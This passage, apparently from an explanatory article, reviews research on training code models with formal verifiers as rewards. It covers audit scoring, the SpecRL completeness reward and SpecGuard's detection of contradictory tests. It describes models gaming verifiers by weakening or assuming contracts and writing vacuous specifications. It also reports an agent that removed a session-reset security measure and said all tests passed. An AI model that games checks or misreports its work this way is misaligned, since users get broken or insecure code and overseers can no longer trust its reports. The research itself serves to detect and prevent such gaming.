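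A lock preserves whatever the reviewer approved, so it would leave the Cowbell contract as `result >= 0`. Before the proof begins, Wesselink and colleagues also run a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and check the contract each time. This exposes a postcondition that the program violates, but one that is too weak will hold on every run.

### An audit that outranks the verifier

When the verifier's verdict serves as a reward, training must block bad submissions and also reward an honest failure more than a dishonest pass. The audit in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* does this in three steps.

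The checker extracts the contract from the submitted program, including the types and termination measures, and compares the parsed contract with the original. It allows reformatting and reordering of independent clauses, but rejects any change that drops a clause, narrows a type or adds a precondition.

It then searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and unproved lemmas. Constructs that were already in the task don't count against the model.

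Finally it computes a score, which in simplified notation is

s = Ω − C − 3U + 2V.

C is 1 if the contract has changed, U is 1 if the model has added an unproved claim, and V is 1 only if the program verifies and passes both checks. Ω lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the proof succeeded. It is a weighted average over the kinds of obligation. When the model writes code and proof together, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has two postconditions and four safety checks, and one postcondition fails, then

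Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so a model gains nothing from adding trivial invariants that are easy to prove.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| verifies with the contract intact and nothing assumed | 2 to 3 |
| honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| verifies against a changed contract | −1 to 0 |
| no submission at all | −1.5 |
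| contains an added assumption | −2 or less |

In the example, the honest attempt scores 0.67. If the model weakens the failing postcondition so that everything verifies, it scores 0, and if it assumes that postcondition, it scores −2. A reward based only on the verifier would have scored both shortcuts as highly as a real proof.

After training, the largest model verified 93.5% of unseen DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof, up from 66.1%. On SWE-Proof, whose contracts describe fixes to real Python projects, its rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. The smaller models gained between 8 and 13 percentage points on DafnyBench. All these figures exclude submissions that failed the audit. A run with the same audit but a reward of only 1 or 0 reached 71.0% on DafnyBench, so partial credit accounted for much of the gain. Audit failures fell to almost zero for the largest model on DafnyBench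 and to 0.4% of its submissions on SWE-Proof code generation.

The paper acknowledges that the search for forbidden constructs can find only those on its list. A new version of a language may add a construct that the list lacks. Comparing contracts also can't show whether the contract describes what the user needs. In one experiment, the model had to submit a repair to the real project as well as a verified program that captured the required behaviour, but the verifier did not check the repair. In the run with the most successful repairs, at most 88.1% of the model's attempts at unseen tasks produced a verified program with its contract intact, and at most 72.5% produced a repair that passed the project's hidden tests.

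### Rewarding complete contracts

Freezing the contract is impossible when writing it is the task. *Re:Form* trained models to write Dafny contracts for existing code with the verifier's verdict in the reward, which can't distinguish a full contract from `ensures true`. In *SpecRL*, Huang and colleagues added a measure of completeness. Their reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the answer contains usable Dafny code,
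- 0.15 if the code compiles,
- 0.30 if it verifies,
- up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects.

A language model proposes inputs, the program computes the right outputs, and the model then proposes plausible wrong ones. For the method that returns the largest element of an array, the wrong outputs include the sum of the elements. A contract that excludes the empty array and requires only that the result be no smaller than any element rejects one of four wrong outputs and scores 0.625. If the contract also covers the empty array and requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of its elements, it rejects three and scores 0.875.

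With the first three parts alone, a vacuous contract such as `ensures true` would score 0.50, while a meaningful contract whose proof fails would score 0.20. The researchers therefore give 0 to contracts with trivial clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, and to answers that change the code or contain `assume`. A less obvious empty clause, such as `a.Length >= 0`, would still earn 0.50 if it went undetected.

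SpecRL was compared with models trained on a reward in the style of *Re:Form* (2025), in which the last 0.50 depends on whether the contract implies a reference contract. In one example, a method searches a list for an item by name. The reference contract says only that if the method reports success, the item exists, and it rejects 2 of 8 wrong results. A model trained with the *Re:Form*-style reward added that the method must report success if the first item matches. That contract rejects 5 of the 8, but it already implies the reference, so a stronger contract would not have earned a higher reward. The SpecRL model wrote a contract saying that the method reports success if and only if the item exists, which rejects all 8.

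The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models on 232 programs that played no part in training, with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected | Contract provably implies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| reward in the style of *Re:Form* | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

The last column matters because the same pipeline produced the wrong outputs used in both training and testing. If that pipeline never produces a certain kind of error, neither the reward nor the test will cover it. The reference contracts are independent of that pipeline, and SpecRL also did better on them, although all the rates are low.

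Models can also game a completeness score. When the researchers removed the 0.30 for verification from the reward and trained a smaller model, the average share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write contracts that reject many outputs but that the program could not be proved to meet. Even with verification included, the reward measures how well a contract fits the program rather than what the user wants, so a contract that describes a faulty program's fault will get the maximum score.

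### Looking for broken tasks beforehand

Some undeserved passes occur on tasks where no program can both follow the description and pass the tests. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives an example from a coding agent. The task description asked the agent to preserve a security measure that resets a user's session identifier, but someone had altered the tests to contradict this requirement. The agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

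SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before the agent starts. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof of

¬∃f: Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no program f can satisfy both. The proof is only as good as the translations, and the researchers found 52 of the 60 certificates they inspected faithful.

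SpecGuard was tested on programming tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved a contradiction in 51.1% of the tasks, reported no conflict in 8.1%, and was inconclusive in 34.9%. The same model, judging without proofs, missed 39.8% of the contradictions. On unaltered tasks, SpecGuard raised more false alarms than the judge, 6.0% against 2.3%. On 22 naturally occurring contradictions in public projects, SpecGuard reported nine and proved eight.

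A proof of this kind would expose an infeasible contract, such as the one that led a model to add an assumption, but it can't expose a weak one. The Cowbell contract, for example, doesn't contradict its description, because a correct program also returns a number that is at least zero.
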